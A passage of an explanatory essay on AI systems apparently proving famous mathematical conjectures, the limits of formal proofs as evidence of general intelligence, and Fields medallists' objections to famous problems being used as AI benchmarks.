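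The proofs are much weaker evidence of breadth. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This possibility is worth taking seriously because a computer can mark proofs automatically, which lets developers train a model on millions of them, but no program can mark a wedding plan. A system built only for mathematics could have produced the same Lean file as an AGI, so we can't tell from the file which kind of system wrote it.

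Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion, calling the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A test named in advance deserves more weight than one chosen afterwards, but this one, like Jakub Pachocki's essay on controlling models, was about danger rather than generality.

### Is solving the problem the point?

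On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving those problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

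Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. They therefore expected whoever proved it to teach them something. Alpöge released his proof before he or anyone else fully understood it. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called this "frankly completely outrageous". Conrad was not a neutral observer, because he had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released an unfinished proof of his own, made without AI, on the same day.

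The medallists question what a proof is worth, not whether it is true, and Alpöge partly agrees with them. He says he now wants to understand, simplify and explain his argument. A correct proof that nobody understands is still a better starting point than no proof, because mathematicians know that studying it won't be wasted effort.

The unit distance result shows that people can come to understand a result after an AI has found it. People improved on the AI's counterexample within weeks. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI the previous October, and three other mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.
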